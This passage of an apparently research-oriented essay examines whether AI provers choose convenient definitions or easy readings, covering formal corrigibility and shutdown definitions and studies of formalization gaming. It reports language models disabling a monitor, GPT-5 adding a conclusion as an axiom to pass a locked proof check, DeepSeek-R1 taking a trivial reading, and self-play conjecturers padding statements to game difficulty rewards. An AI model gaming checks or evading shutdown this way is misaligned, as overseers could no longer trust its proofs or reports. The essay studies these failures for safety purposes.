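Nayebi turns the same five desiderata into a definition of corrigibility and proves that an agent can satisfy it. The agent maximizes a weighted sum of five utilities, which reward deferring to a human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. In the one-round version, the agent can wait for a human's approval, turn itself off, or act immediately, which disables the switch. Waiting scores +1 for deference, and the other two moves score −1. If deference has a large enough weight, every optimal agent waits.

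This is an advance in one respect, because it gives a designer explicit weights and a bound on how often an imperfectly trained agent will fail. But several of the desiderata hold for different reasons than in the 2015 model. In that model, an agent that saw the button pressed could ignore it, so its obedience had to be proved. Nayebi's game ends whenever the human chooses "off", so the multi-round condition for shutdown on request holds for every agent, whatever its values.

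Nayebi builds the conclusion about successors into the definition of spawning a subagent, under which the new agent inherits its parent's values. Nayebi says so openly, arguing that nobody could verify arbitrary successors in general. Hard-wiring values this way may be good engineering, but it doesn't settle whether an agent would bother to make its construction software obedient, which is what worried Soares and colleagues.

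The term for keeping the switch usable has a more technical problem. Its formula counts the switch as functional if a human's "off" command leads to a shutdown state, but it defines shutdown states to include every state that such a command leads to. The switch therefore always counts as working, and the term equals 0 whatever the agent does. The main theorem still holds because the deference term is enough to make the agent wait, but the switch term adds no protection. A separate test for shutdown, such as whether the agent's processes have stopped, would fix the definition.

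Nayebi also uses "truthful" literally, so silence counts as truthful. He acknowledges that a true message can omit crucial information, and he includes the term for irreversible effects partly for this reason. However, once the safety terms are satisfied, the agent chooses among the remaining truthful messages by how the human's likely reply would affect its task utility. If more than one message remains, the agent can steer the shutdown decision by choosing which truths to tell. Soares and colleagues had listed psychological manipulation of the programmers among the behaviours they wanted to prevent.

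Nayebi's guarantee that an agent will benefit people overall despite errors in training is close to vacuous for games with many rounds. It requires g ≥ B, where g is the lowest expected task utility in any safe situation and B is the upper bound on task utility in one round. Since g can't exceed B, the two must be equal, so the task has to go as well as possible in every safe situation. The permitted error is then also 0, according to the paper's formula. The one-round version of the guarantee doesn't have this problem.

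Hudson defines a goal as corrigible if the agent's optimal actions would stay the same were the goal guaranteed to survive every update sent through designated channels. The idea is that an agent with no reason to protect its goal will act the same whether or not the goal is in danger. But if an agent cares only about its next action and is rewarded for pressing a button that blocks shutdown signals, its best action is to press the button in either case, so its goal counts as corrigible. The goals Hudson constructs behave better than the definition requires, because they include a small bonus for accepting updates. In tests with three language models, prompting them with such a goal cut the rate at which they disabled a monitor from 73% to 1%.

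To handle successor agents, Hudson assumes a known list of actions that create incorrigible agents and penalizes those actions. Hudson leaves for later work a full definition of which actions create new agents.

The desiderata can also be revised. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, drops the ban on causing shutdown requests, arguing that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage its own shutdown. An agent could then build an arm to press its shutdown button on tails without violating any of the remaining desiderata.

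Convenient assumptions can also support pessimistic theorems. Thorstad examines a result by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which implies that an agent will reliably prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it expects to do better by staying on. One of the theorem's six assumptions is that the agent cares only about outcomes, not about whether it has manipulated the button. This excludes an agent that objects to tampering itself, and Thorstad points out that some natural responses to the theorem reject the assumption. Formal accounts of power-seeking also depend on their definitions.

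### Why these errors are hard to catch

Altair argues in *Agent foundations* that his field is neither ordinary mathematics nor ordinary science. It gets little help from conflicts with trusted theorems, which soon expose a bad definition in most of mathematics, or from failed predictions, which expose a bad theory in experimental science. He can't experiment on powerful agents because they don't exist yet, and he thinks current AI models don't display the phenomenon he wants to understand. He spends his time reading mathematics, thinking and trying to prove theorems, and the closest he comes to an experiment is looking for earlier papers or discussing his ideas with other researchers.

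Altair believes that people already have the information they need about agents, much as the axioms and definitions of mathematics already determine whether a conjecture is true. But that comparison takes the definitions as given, and agent foundations still lacks them. In a long reply to his post, a critic points out that humans and current AI models are both agents to some extent, so a theory of agency should make testable claims about them. Another commenter lists concepts that began as pure thought, including Turing machines and information theory. The critic answers that experiments then corrected the early versions or eliminated the wrong ones.

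*Our research agenda* describes problems that lack well-defined success criteria, where the task is to find the definitions. According to *Deconfusion*, researchers have strong intuitions that certain formal objects should be definable and have certain provable properties. These intuitions may be good evidence, but if researchers judge a definition partly by whether it yields the expected theorem, a convenient definition will look like a success.

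John Wentworth, who also works on agent foundations, has a stricter standard. In *Why Agent Foundations?*, he defends the search for what he calls *true names*, mathematical formulations that still capture a concept when somebody optimizes hard for them. Suppose an engineer wants a device to reveal nothing about a secret number x, which is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1. If the device publishes y = x², the correlation between x and y is exactly 0, but anyone who sees y = 0 knows the secret. So zero correlation, though precise and easy to check, is the wrong definition of revealing nothing. Zero mutual information is a correct one, because it holds only if learning y doesn't change the probability of any value of x.

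A true name doesn't have to be measured perfectly. *Why Agent Foundations?* argues that "Goodhart problems are about generalization, not approximation". If a proxy is always within ε of the true utility, maximizing the proxy loses at most 2ε of true utility. Convenient definitions usually don't stay this close in every case. The definition that the cable-cutting system satisfies agrees with common sense about most machines but is completely wrong about that one. Similarly, utility indifference looks sound until an agent optimizes U in a world with a coin. Soares and colleagues found this flaw by considering what an optimizer would do, which a system has no reason to do when it is rewarded for accepted proofs.

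Even researchers who look for such flaws can miss them. Max Harms proposed a formal measure of corrigibility in *CAST* and warned that it almost certainly didn't capture what he meant by the word. He later added that the formalism had "failed catastrophically". The formula rewarded an agent for ruining the world when people's actions reflected their values, and Harms said that none of the researchers who read the work seemed to notice.

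Joe Carlsmith considers how people could judge such work if AI systems produced it in bulk. He distinguishes research that improves a number, research that resembles normal science, and conceptual research, which people can judge by little except thinking and arguing. He is fairly optimistic about automating research that experiments or formal methods can check. But he counts formalizing concepts as conceptual research, which he thinks people have a weak record of evaluating.

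A machine-checked theorem about corrigibility belongs to both categories, so a reader may be as confident in the whole result as in its proof, when only the proof warrants that confidence. Carlsmith also observes that people evaluate research partly by how it was produced. They often have good evidence that a human colleague is honestly trying to do good work, but may lack such evidence for an AI system. A reader of the 2015 paper can see that its authors looked for failures. If an AI system submitted only the favourable definition and its theorem, readers would have to find the coin and the machinery themselves.

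Carlsmith expects automated experimental research to help people test methods for evaluating conceptual work, and he notes that some conceptual questions become testable as AI advances. He is also cautiously optimistic that building AI systems as good as the best human alignment researchers won't require major conceptual advances that nobody can test.

Sceptics doubt that better evaluation would be enough. A commenter on *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a 2026 discussion of how mathematicians might contribute to AI safety, thinks many problems in agent foundations are either ill-defined or too hard. One example is reasoning about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. Nothing fits that description exactly, so somebody has to work out philosophically what properties a substitute should have. Proofs about programs in general are hard because programs vary so much.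 Researchers in such areas make progress where there is enough structure, but the commenter worries that making the problems tractable may remove all their relevance to AI. A working mathematician in the discussion agrees.

If this is right, the correlation between fidelity and provability is negative for much of the field. The commenter allows that progress is still possible, and some informal ideas do have definitions that are both faithful and tractable, such as mutual information. Nobody knows yet whether corrigibility has one. AI systems have also started to write the field's questions. Another mathematician in the discussion reports that Claude and GPT generated more than 100 pages of open problems in AI safety, organised into eight research agendas, which he has released for other mathematicians to work on.

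## Do AI systems choose the reading that is easiest to prove?

AI systems sometimes prove a statement that is easier than the one people had in mind. That isn't enough to show that they favour easy statements, because it can happen for several reasons. The question may be ambiguous enough that a competent reader could take it in more than one way. The source may misstate the problem, so that even a perfect reader would work on the wrong one. Or the system or its users may keep the attempts that succeed, and more of those come from easy readings.

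Ambiguity and faulty sources can supply easy readings, which selection then makes common among the successes. A list of conventions reduces ambiguity, and a correction repairs a faulty source. But neither would stop a system from picking a convenient definition of corrigibility, because corrigibility has no agreed definition to list.

### 700 problems from Paul Erdős

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom has collected on a website since 2023. "Open" on the site means roughly that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and found none. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Aletheia, an AI research agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini Deep Think model. In December 2025, the team tried Aletheia on all 700 problems then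 marked open.

Aletheia wrote its solutions in ordinary mathematical prose, not in Lean. It has a built-in verifier, also an AI, which reads the prose and looks for errors. This left 212 answers that might be correct. Mathematicians then graded them, at first quickly and mostly outside their own specialities, with experts taking over once the pool was small. They couldn't give a definite verdict on 12, in some cases because the question itself was open-ended. The other 200 came out as follows:

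| Verdict | Answers | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but not an answer to the intended question | 50 | 25% |
| Correct, and an answer to the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

Of the 63 technically correct answers, 50 (79%) were based on a misreading of the problem. Feng and colleagues call these 50 mathematically vacuous, and say that the misreading often, though not always, made the problem trivial. Of the 13 that addressed the intended question, nine had solutions already in the literature. The remaining four seemed to be new, but the team judged that none of them would make a research paper by itself.

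The graders did not always agree on whether an answer was correct. Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's original answer to one problem, and four accepted it. The fifth thought one step was too loosely justified, and they still disagreed after discussing it. A proof checker would have settled such a dispute, but it would have accepted correct formal versions of the 50 vacuous answers as well as of the 13 others.

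Most of the misreadings came from ambiguity. Bloom's site sets out its definitional conventions, so a person who had read it would have known which sense of a technical term was meant. Nobody had given Aletheia these conventions, and it often picked a different, equally valid sense. For example, it confused additive convolution with Dirichlet convolution, both standard ways of combining two functions on the whole numbers. Take the function that equals 1 on the members of a set of numbers and 0 elsewhere. Its additive convolution with itself counts the ways to write a number as a sum of two members, and its Dirichlet convolution with itself counts the ways to write it as a product of two members. A proof about the sums may not answer the question about products.

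Some problems were already misstated in the sources, either because the website had miscopied them or left out a condition, or because Erdős himself had made a mistake. Aletheia produced a correct, nontrivial solution to problem 75 as listed, and the team learned only from outside experts that this wasn't the intended problem. The site had accurately transcribed it from a 1995 paper in which Erdős had formulated it incorrectly. No list of conventions would have prevented this, and it is hard to blame the system for it.

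The DeepMind researchers think the model also tends to interpret an ambiguous question in whichever way is easiest to answer. A system could do this within a single attempt, by considering several readings and writing up the one for which it finds an argument.

The 79% figure can't establish this, however, because it covers only answers that turned out to be correct. Even if ambiguity made problems harder about as often as it made them easier, the harder versions would mostly end in failure and so be missing from the 63. The relevant comparison is between the success rates of attempts at the intended question and attempts at other questions, which depend on how many of the 137 flawed answers addressed the intended question. If 29 or more did, attempts at the intended question succeeded less often. If 100 did, the success rates were about 12% for the intended question and 57% for other questions.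 A number below 29 would be surprising, since the most common way to fail at an open problem is to give a flawed argument for the right statement. So selection for success probably contributed to the 79% figure, whether or not the model leaned towards easy readings when it started.

The verifier also contributes to this selection. It screened 700 attempts for correctness, and a proof of a trivial statement is more likely to be correct than a proof of a hard one. Unless the verifier also compared each answer with what Erdős probably meant, screening would have raised the share of misreadings among the answers that passed, even if the model had interpreted every problem at random.

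These results are a year old, and newer models have surpassed the one behind Aletheia. A stronger model should solve more of the problems as intended, which would lower the share of vacuous answers. The missing conventions would also be easy to supply.

### Logic problems with a chance to give up

Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, looked for the same behaviour in a more controlled setting and mostly didn't find it. They gave GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, two models from 2025, 303 short logic problems in English. In each problem, the model has to say whether a conclusion is true, false or uncertain given some premises. One worked example in the prompts has the premises "The cat is blue" and "If someone is blue then they are nice", and asks whether the cat is nice.

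The model had to translate the premises into Lean as axioms, translate the conclusion as a theorem, and then prove the theorem or its negation. Mathlib has no definitions of the predicates (being blue, being nice), which were invented for the task. The model could write any axioms, including one stating that the cat is nice, and Lean would then accept a one-line proof that the cat is nice.

Kim and colleagues call an error *formalization gaming* if it lets a proof compile that a faithful translation would not have allowed. This definition doesn't depend on what the model intended. They treat an error that stops a proof from compiling as an ordinary mistake.

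In what they call unified generation, the model wrote the axioms, the theorem and the proof in one go. They tried three versions of the instructions:

- In the *baseline* version, the model chose its own answer. One of its three worked examples ended with "Uncertain" and no proof.
- In the *directed* version, the model had to prove a given answer or report failure. Each problem ran twice, once with each answer.
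- The *nudged* version was the same as the directed one, but with a hint that a literal translation might not be sufficient, and without the example of reporting failure.

A useful test is to ask the model to prove a conclusion in one run and disprove it in another. If it succeeds at both, it must have changed the translation between runs, unless the premises contradict each other.

The models usually gave up instead of forcing a proof. In the baseline version, they answered "Uncertain" in 27–43% of cases, and when they answered true or false, they were right 94–98% of the time. In the directed and nudged versions, they reported failure in 40–76% of cases. On FOLIO, the dataset that supplied 203 of the problems, 7 to 11 problems per model and condition had successful proofs in both directions. Most of these problems had contradictory premises, and only 0 to 4 remained after the researchers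 removed the faulty ones. The results were less clear on the other dataset, Multi-LogiEval, where the researchers attributed 27 cases to unfaithful translation and 33 to defects in the questions.

They also used another model, Claude Opus 4.5, to check 124 wrong answers from unified generation, which classified the translation as faithful in 95 of them. The hint seems to have had some effect, since 17 of the 49 wrong answers under the nudged instructions had unfaithful translations, compared with 12 of 75 under the other two sets of instructions. But these numbers are small, and Kim and colleagues conclude that unified generation showed no systematic gaming.

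### Separating the translator from the prover

Kim and colleagues also tested a safeguard in which the translation is fixed before the search for a proof begins. The model first translated the premises and the conclusion, leaving the proof blank. It then received that translation along with the original English and had to fill in the proof without changing anything else.

GPT-5 added axioms to the translation that was supposed to be locked in 107 of 909 runs, or about 12%. The researchers set aside two of these cases because the problems were faulty, and classified the other 105. In 59 of them, GPT-5 had added the conclusion itself as an axiom. In 17 it had added a piece of common knowledge that the premises didn't state, which is more forgivable. In 12 it had made the axioms contradictory, so any conclusion would follow from them.

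GPT-5 seems to add axioms as a fallback after failed attempts. The 105 cases came from 88 problems, and on 73 of those problems GPT-5 added an axiom in some runs but not in others. Runs with an added axiom took 2.06 attempts on average, compared with 1.31 for runs without one. This fits the earlier account of causal Goodhart, in which a prover that gets stuck adds an assumption.

The design of the second stage may have encouraged it. The prompt asked for complete code with a valid proof, and its only worked example was a success, whereas the baseline version included an example of leaving a theorem unproved. The model could still answer "Uncertain" after its code, but it couldn't send a bad translation back to the first stage. Both models were less accurate than in the baseline. On the FOLIO problems where the right answer was "Uncertain", GPT-5 gave a definite answer 90 times over three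 runs, up from 13 in the baseline. Added axioms can't explain the whole increase, since there were only 73 of them on FOLIO in total.

The lock was only an instruction, and an enforced lock would have caught these cases. Comparator would have rejected the added axioms, and Kim and colleagues found them just by comparing the two files.

DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the locked translation. Its errors came in the first stage, where comparing files can't detect them. In one problem, the premise was that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion was that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympics. The premise is about a place and the conclusion is about an event, so a faithful proof needs a rule that whoever wins the most medals at the place where an event is held wins the most medals at that event. DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its reasoning that reading the premise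 as a statement about the event would make the theorem trivial. It then used that reading, which made the premise identical to the conclusion, and the proof succeeded.

On the same problem, GPT-5 instead kept the place and the event separate, couldn't derive the conclusion, and added it as an axiom in the second stage. But it then reported "Uncertain", acknowledging that the axiom wasn't legitimate. Anyone who checked only whether the code compiled, without reading the final answer, would have counted this as a proof.

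The DeepSeek-R1 case comes closest in the study to a model knowingly taking an easy reading, but it is one case, and the reading isn't absurd. Most people would treat winning the most medals in Tokyo as the same thing as winning the most medals at the Tokyo Olympics. The official answer to the problem was "True", so a score based on final answers would have favoured DeepSeek-R1 over GPT-5.

The counts of such cases may be too low. Claude Opus 4.5, the judge, missed this one, and it also missed a case in unified generation where DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the substitution in its reasoning and concluded there that the answer was uncertain, but then answered "True". The correct answer was "False".

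### Why the two studies can disagree

The two results describe different sets of answers, so they may not conflict as much as they seem to. Of Aletheia's correct answers, 79% were answers to the wrong question. Kim and colleagues found little sign of gaming in unified generation, but their figure of 29 unfaithful translations out of 124 is a share of the wrong answers, and they checked only a sample of the correct ones. They could easily have missed a misreading that led to a correct-looking proof, which the Aletheia figure would include.

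The difficulty of the problems matters even more. Suppose a model misreads 100 problems out of 1,000, and each misreading makes the problem trivial, so the model solves all 100. If the problems are easy and it solves 60% of the other 900, it has 540 faithful solutions, and misreadings make up about 16% of its successes. If the problems are hard and it solves only 2% of the 900, it has 18 faithful solutions, and misreadings make up about 85%. The 2% is realistic for open problems, since Aletheia gave a correct answer to the intended question for 13 of 700.

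A model can therefore look reliable on a benchmark and produce mostly irrelevant theorems in research, even if it behaves the same way in both. The same effect appeared with the weak prover in the count of 100 definitions, except that here it applies to readings instead of definitions. The Erdős problems are probably a better guide than the benchmark to using such systems on corrigibility or power-seeking, because the hard proofs are the ones that matter there.

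Two other differences point the same way. The logic problems use everyday words in short sentences, so they are harder to misread than a technical problem that depends on conventions stated elsewhere. The models in the logic study could also give up, and the study recorded that as a legitimate outcome. The Erdős team concentrated on the answers that passed the verifier, so honest failures dropped out of the graded answers.

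Neither study tests what happens in training, so neither shows whether a model would learn to prefer easy definitions if its developers rewarded it for accepted proofs and let it write the definitions. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 were already trained when Kim and colleagues gave them these problems, and no reward in the experiment depended on the result. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not test stronger pressure than a mild hint.

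### The Navier–Stokes equations with a force

In both studies, the easy reading was a mistake. But in September 2026 an AI system proved an easier version of a famous problem, and the official rules explicitly allowed that version.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u − νΔu + ∇p = f, with div u = 0.

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p is its pressure, ν is its viscosity (which tends to smooth out the motion), and f is an external force such as gravity. The condition div u = 0 means the fluid can't be compressed. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth could reach infinite speed in finite time, which mathematicians call *blow-up*.

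In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for an answer. The official problem, which Charles Fefferman wrote, consists of four statements, and a proof of any one of them counts as a solution:

- **A:** In unbounded space with no external force, every suitable smooth starting flow stays smooth forever.
- **B:** The same holds for flows that repeat periodically in space.
- **C:** In unbounded space, there is a smooth starting flow and a smooth external force for which no solution stays smooth forever.
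- **D:** The same as C, for flows that repeat periodically.

A is false exactly when some flow blows up with no force. Such a flow would also establish C, because a force of zero is a smooth force. But a blow-up that needs a smooth force would establish C without refuting A, so A and C could both have been true. Somebody looking for a counterexample therefore has more ways to establish C than to refute A.

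OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of C and D. In the solution, the fluid starts at rest, a smooth force acts on it, and it forms a spinning vortex that shrinks, stretches and speeds up without limit while its total energy stays finite. About 10,000 AI agents worked on the proof at once, and found it 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first of them. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to formalize and check the proof in Lean. (According to Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one, which is a separate matter from which statement OpenAI chose to prove.)

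Allowing a force f makes the problem nearly trivial. Any incompressible flow that blows up satisfies the equation if f is defined as whatever the left-hand side gives for that flow. But f must stay smooth at the moment of blow-up, and for most flows it doesn't.

A toy equation with one variable shows the difficulty. Take dx/dt + x = f and choose x = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. Then f = 1/(1 − t)² + 1/(1 − t), which also becomes infinite, so this force f isn't allowed. With dx/dt − x² = f, the same x gives f = 0, because the two infinite terms cancel exactly. OpenAI's agents had to find a flow whose infinite terms cancel well enough to leave a smooth remainder. Fefferman's smoothness requirement thus ruled out the easy proofs, and the proof that the agents found was difficult.

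It did not rule out a contrived force, though, which bothered some experts. Most of them think of the problem without a force, according to Howlett in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, because they want to know whether a fluid's own dynamics can make the equations break down. Luis Silvestre, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, said that OpenAI had settled the Clay problem but not the main problem. Diego Córdoba disagreed, pointing out that all known fluids are under some external force. He and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent the previous few years working out how to build a force that triggers a blow-up, so human mathematicians were working on the forced version before any AI system was.

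The two versions differ for this kind of flow. Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026), in *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations*, considered flows that share two features with OpenAI's: a certain limit on how fast they grow in each direction, and perfect rotational symmetry in a small core around the point of blow-up. They proved that such a flow can't blow up there if the force is zero, or if the force stays suitably bounded and is *real analytic* in space, meaning that it matches its Taylor series near every point.

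A real analytic function's values in one small region determine its values everywhere around it, whereas a smooth function can be zero in one region and start to rise in the next. If the force is real analytic, the velocity is too at every moment before the blow-up. The symmetry of the core must then extend to the whole surrounding region, and another theorem in the paper excludes blow-up for fully symmetric flows that grow at this rate. OpenAI's force is smooth but not real analytic, so this argument does not apply to it.

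Howlett concluded from this that the AI result would never answer the question mathematicians care about. That is true of OpenAI's construction, but the theorem covers only flows with both features, so a different approach could still work. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster posted a proof of blow-up with no external force, made with heavy use of AI and formalized in Lean. Tao (2026) explains in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that they computed an approximate solution that repeats itself on ever smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it.

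### Was the easier version a choice?

OpenAI's system didn't misread anything, because the agents that succeeded answered the question they were given. People had written the four statements 26 years earlier, and OpenAI's researchers deliberately covered all of them, giving A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others. Experts disagree about whether a force belongs in the problem, so the source wasn't faulty in the way that Erdős's 1995 paper was.

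OpenAI's approach is better described as selecting for success than as choosing the easiest reading. It tried several statements and published the one that worked. It also moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes once that looked most promising, a sensible use of a limited budget. The agents trying to prove that unforced flows stay smooth could not have succeeded, because the claim is false. The agents looking for a blow-up could have satisfied statement C with an unforced flow, which existed, but they found a forced one first. That was selection by difficulty, and further work removed it in less than eleven weeks.

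The same project also provides some evidence that AI systems do not generally drift towards easier versions. As a warm-up, OpenAI gave its agents the corresponding question for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and produced a blow-up with no external force, which is a stronger result than a blow-up with one. This is weaker evidence if the prompt asked for the unforced version.

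A proof of any of the four statements is given the same name, so it is hard for a reader to tell which one was proved. The headline of Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) is accurate under the official rules, but it would have been the same for A, B, C or D. Fluid dynamicists knew at once which version OpenAI had proved and what it left open, because they had argued about forced and unforced flows for years, but a new definition of corrigibility has no comparable group of experts.

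### Lean code for a different theorem

A weaker statement can also replace the main one without anyone intending it to. OpenAI's October release of mathematics papers included 290 theorems with Lean code. Buzzard reports on Xena that in around 38 of these (13%), the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem.

OpenAI described the files only as Lean code to go with the papers, and Buzzard's impression is that the company published while some of the formalizations were still incomplete. So the files aren't evidence that a model swapped a hard theorem for an easy one to pass a check.

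One of the papers proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, for any dimension and any kind of number system. The main theorem in the accompanying code is not the conjecture but Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Buzzard considers impressive in itself. The code is in a folder of challenges for comparator, but readers have to open the paper to learn that the challenge is the corollary.

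A partial formalization tends to contain whatever was easiest to finish, so the checked part of a paper is likely to be easier than the rest. A reader who assumed that Lean code meant a computer had checked the main result would be wrong about roughly one in eight of these theorems. The reader can catch the error just by comparing the paper's main theorem with the Lean theorem, as long as the paper states its theorem clearly and the reader knows what the terms mean.

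## What happens when AI systems invent their own concepts and conjectures?

People wrote the Erdős problems, the logic puzzles and the four Navier–Stokes statements before any AI system attempted them. The selection argument applies most directly to systems that write their own conjectures and, in a few cases, their own definitions. Nearly all of these systems work in pure mathematics, where a new definition doesn't have to match an existing idea, so they can't show a loss of fidelity. They can still show whether a reward changes what a system proposes, and in which direction.

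### Lenat's AM

Lenat (1976) described AM, a program that developed new mathematical concepts by following heuristics, or rules of thumb. AM stored each concept as a short Lisp program. For example, it represented the equality of two numbers as a program that checked whether two lists had the same length. AM made new concepts by altering and combining these programs. It then ran them on examples and conjectured whatever patterns it found, but didn't try to prove its conjectures.

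Lenat's *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* describes AM, a program with 250 heuristics. Some heuristics added tasks to a list, with reasons for doing each one, and AM always took the task with the highest priority. One task was to generalize the concept of a prime number, because primes had proved so useful. Other heuristics rated new concepts for usefulness and "interestingness", and AM did more work on concepts related to those that rated well. AM started with about a hundred simple concepts in set theory, such as union. In an hour it rediscovered hundreds of common concepts, including the natural numbers and arithmetic, and the theorem that whole numbers factor into primes in only one way.

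Most of AM's other concepts were already known or useless. One useless concept tested whether two objects were equal and then inserted the answer, true or false, into a third object.

AM eventually stopped finding much that was new. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, recall that AM seemed to be held back because it could not discover heuristics for the new fields it opened up. Lenat's next program, Eurisko, therefore searched for heuristics as well. But Lenat and Brown came to think that the way AM represented concepts had mattered more. Many mathematical ideas can be written as very short Lisp programs, so a small change to one often produces another meaningful idea. Lenat (1983) applied Eurisko to eight fields, including the design of naval fleets. In new fields, the representation needed careful engineering before small changes gave sensible results.

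In Lisp, the concepts that were easier for AM to construct also tended to make more sense. This pattern depended on Lisp and elementary mathematics, and it may not hold for Lean and corrigibility. The definition that the cable-cutting system satisfies is about as short as a definition of corrigibility can be.

A later program, HR, handled empty concepts better. *Discovery of Invariants through Automated Theory Formation* (2011) explains that HR kept a table of examples for each concept. If two concepts had the same table, HR conjectured that they were equivalent. If a table was empty, HR conjectured that nothing satisfied the concept. This gave people an explicit claim to check, where the empty concept might otherwise have led to vacuous theorems.

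### Provers that set their own problems

Researchers now build such systems mainly to train theorem provers. In *self-play*, a conjecturer proposes statements, a solver tries to prove them, and a proof checker verifies the proofs. One model may be both conjecturer and solver. The solver learns from the proofs that pass, but the conjecturer needs its own reward. Rewarding it for every provable statement would encourage trivial ones such as 0 = 0, and the solver learns nothing from statements it never proves. The conjecturer therefore gets the highest reward for statements that the solver can prove, but not easily.

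*Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called Minimo that starts with only the axioms of a field and an untrained model. When Minimo proves a conjecture, it calculates how likely the solver was to produce that proof. It labels the conjectures with the least likely 10% of proofs as hard, those with the most likely 50% as trivial, and the rest as easy. The conjecturer learns what statements with each label look like so that it can try to propose hard ones.

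In *STP*, Dong and Ma (2025) started from a model that could already write Lean. Their conjecturer sees a theorem with its proof and proposes a related statement, which the solver tries to prove 32 times. The conjecturer can learn from that statement only if between one and eight of the attempts succeed.

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, describe a system called SGS in which part of the conjecturer's reward is graded. If the solver succeeds in a fraction s of its eight attempts at a conjecture, this part is 1 − s. It is 0 if every attempt fails or if the conjecture is among the easiest 30% in its batch. One success in eight therefore gives 0.875, and four give 0.5.

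Suppose each attempt succeeds independently with probability p. Leaving aside the rule about the easiest 30%, the expected reward is

(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸.

The first term is the average of 1 − s, and the second removes the credit for cases in which all eight attempts fail.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds (p) | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 0.05 | 0.29 |
| 0.26 | 0.65 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 |
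| 0.90 | 0.10 |

The conjecturer's reward peaks when the solver's success rate is about 26%. As the solver improves, conjectures that once earned the most reward become too easy, and the conjecturer has to find harder ones.

This formula does not depend on what the conjecture is about. Neither does the network in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026), which links two theorems if each prover under consideration has nearly the same success rate on both, so a theorem about primes can be linked to one about triangles.

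Self-play trains better provers. Dong and Ma's system proved 28.5% of the statements in a large Lean dataset, compared with a previous best of 13.2%. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with SGS eventually solved more of its target theorems than a related 671-billion-parameter model did in four attempts at each.

### Padding, copies and chains of "or"

Minimo's conjectures became harder over five rounds of training. In group theory, the average proof grew from 2.67 steps to 5. But Poesia and colleagues report that Minimo mostly achieved this by making the statements longer and more complicated. In the last round, the conjecture with the longest proof was

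for every g in the group, if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))).

Here e is the identity element, so multiplying by it changes nothing. Removing the extra copies of e turns the conclusion into e = (g⁻¹)², which is the theorem's assumption, so the theorem is trivial even though its proof takes nine steps.

Poesia and colleagues trace the problem to Minimo's fixed library. Minimo can't add definitions or reuse its theorems as lemmas, so it has no concise way to state anything deep. If they're right, letting a system invent definitions would reduce the padding. Training still made Minimo better at proving theorems it hadn't trained on, taken from a logic textbook and a Lean teaching game.

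Dong and Ma tried to prevent artificially complicated conjectures with an "elegancy" filter. Of the conjectures that meet the other conditions, it removes the 20% whose proofs are shortest relative to their statements. They also give more weight to conjectures that resemble the unproved theorems in their dataset, to keep the conjecturer from settling on one topic. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) nevertheless lists concentrating on specific topics among the system's problems.

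One conjecture from the last round of Dong and Ma's Lean experiment was that dividing xⁿ − 1 by x − 1 leaves a remainder of at most 1. The conjecturer had started from a theorem that x − 1 divides xⁿ − 1, which means the remainder is always 0. Dong and Ma concede that the conjecture is unusual and its bound isn't tight, but suggest it may help the model connect algebra with number theory.

Bailey and colleagues ran self-play for much longer and saw a more severe collapse. When they rewarded the conjecturer only for difficulty, it began writing conclusions that joined many alternatives with "or". Fewer than 10% of the target theorems have an "or" in the conclusion, but the share among the conjectures rose above 80% and kept climbing towards 100%. The average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the length of the average conclusion in the target theorems.

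A chain of alternatives joined by "or" probably earns a high reward because it is true if any one of them is, while the solver has to work out which one to prove. Each added alternative also makes the statement logically weaker, so the conjecturer can make a theorem less informative and harder to prove at the same time.

Their fix was a third component, the Guide, which is a lightly adapted copy of the original model. It rates each conjecture's relevance to an unsolved target theorem from 0 to 5, the complexity of its conclusion from 0 to 4, and its redundancy as 0 or 1. The score is

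relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy),

or 0 if the complexity is 3 or 4 or the sum is negative. SGS multiplies the reward for difficulty by this score. With the Guide, the conjectures kept roughly the same length and share of "or" conclusions as the target theorems.

Bailey and colleagues developed the Guide's instructions over a long trial run, in which they read the conjectures, identified flaws and added instructions to mark them down. The Guide may be worse at catching flaws that nobody has noticed yet.

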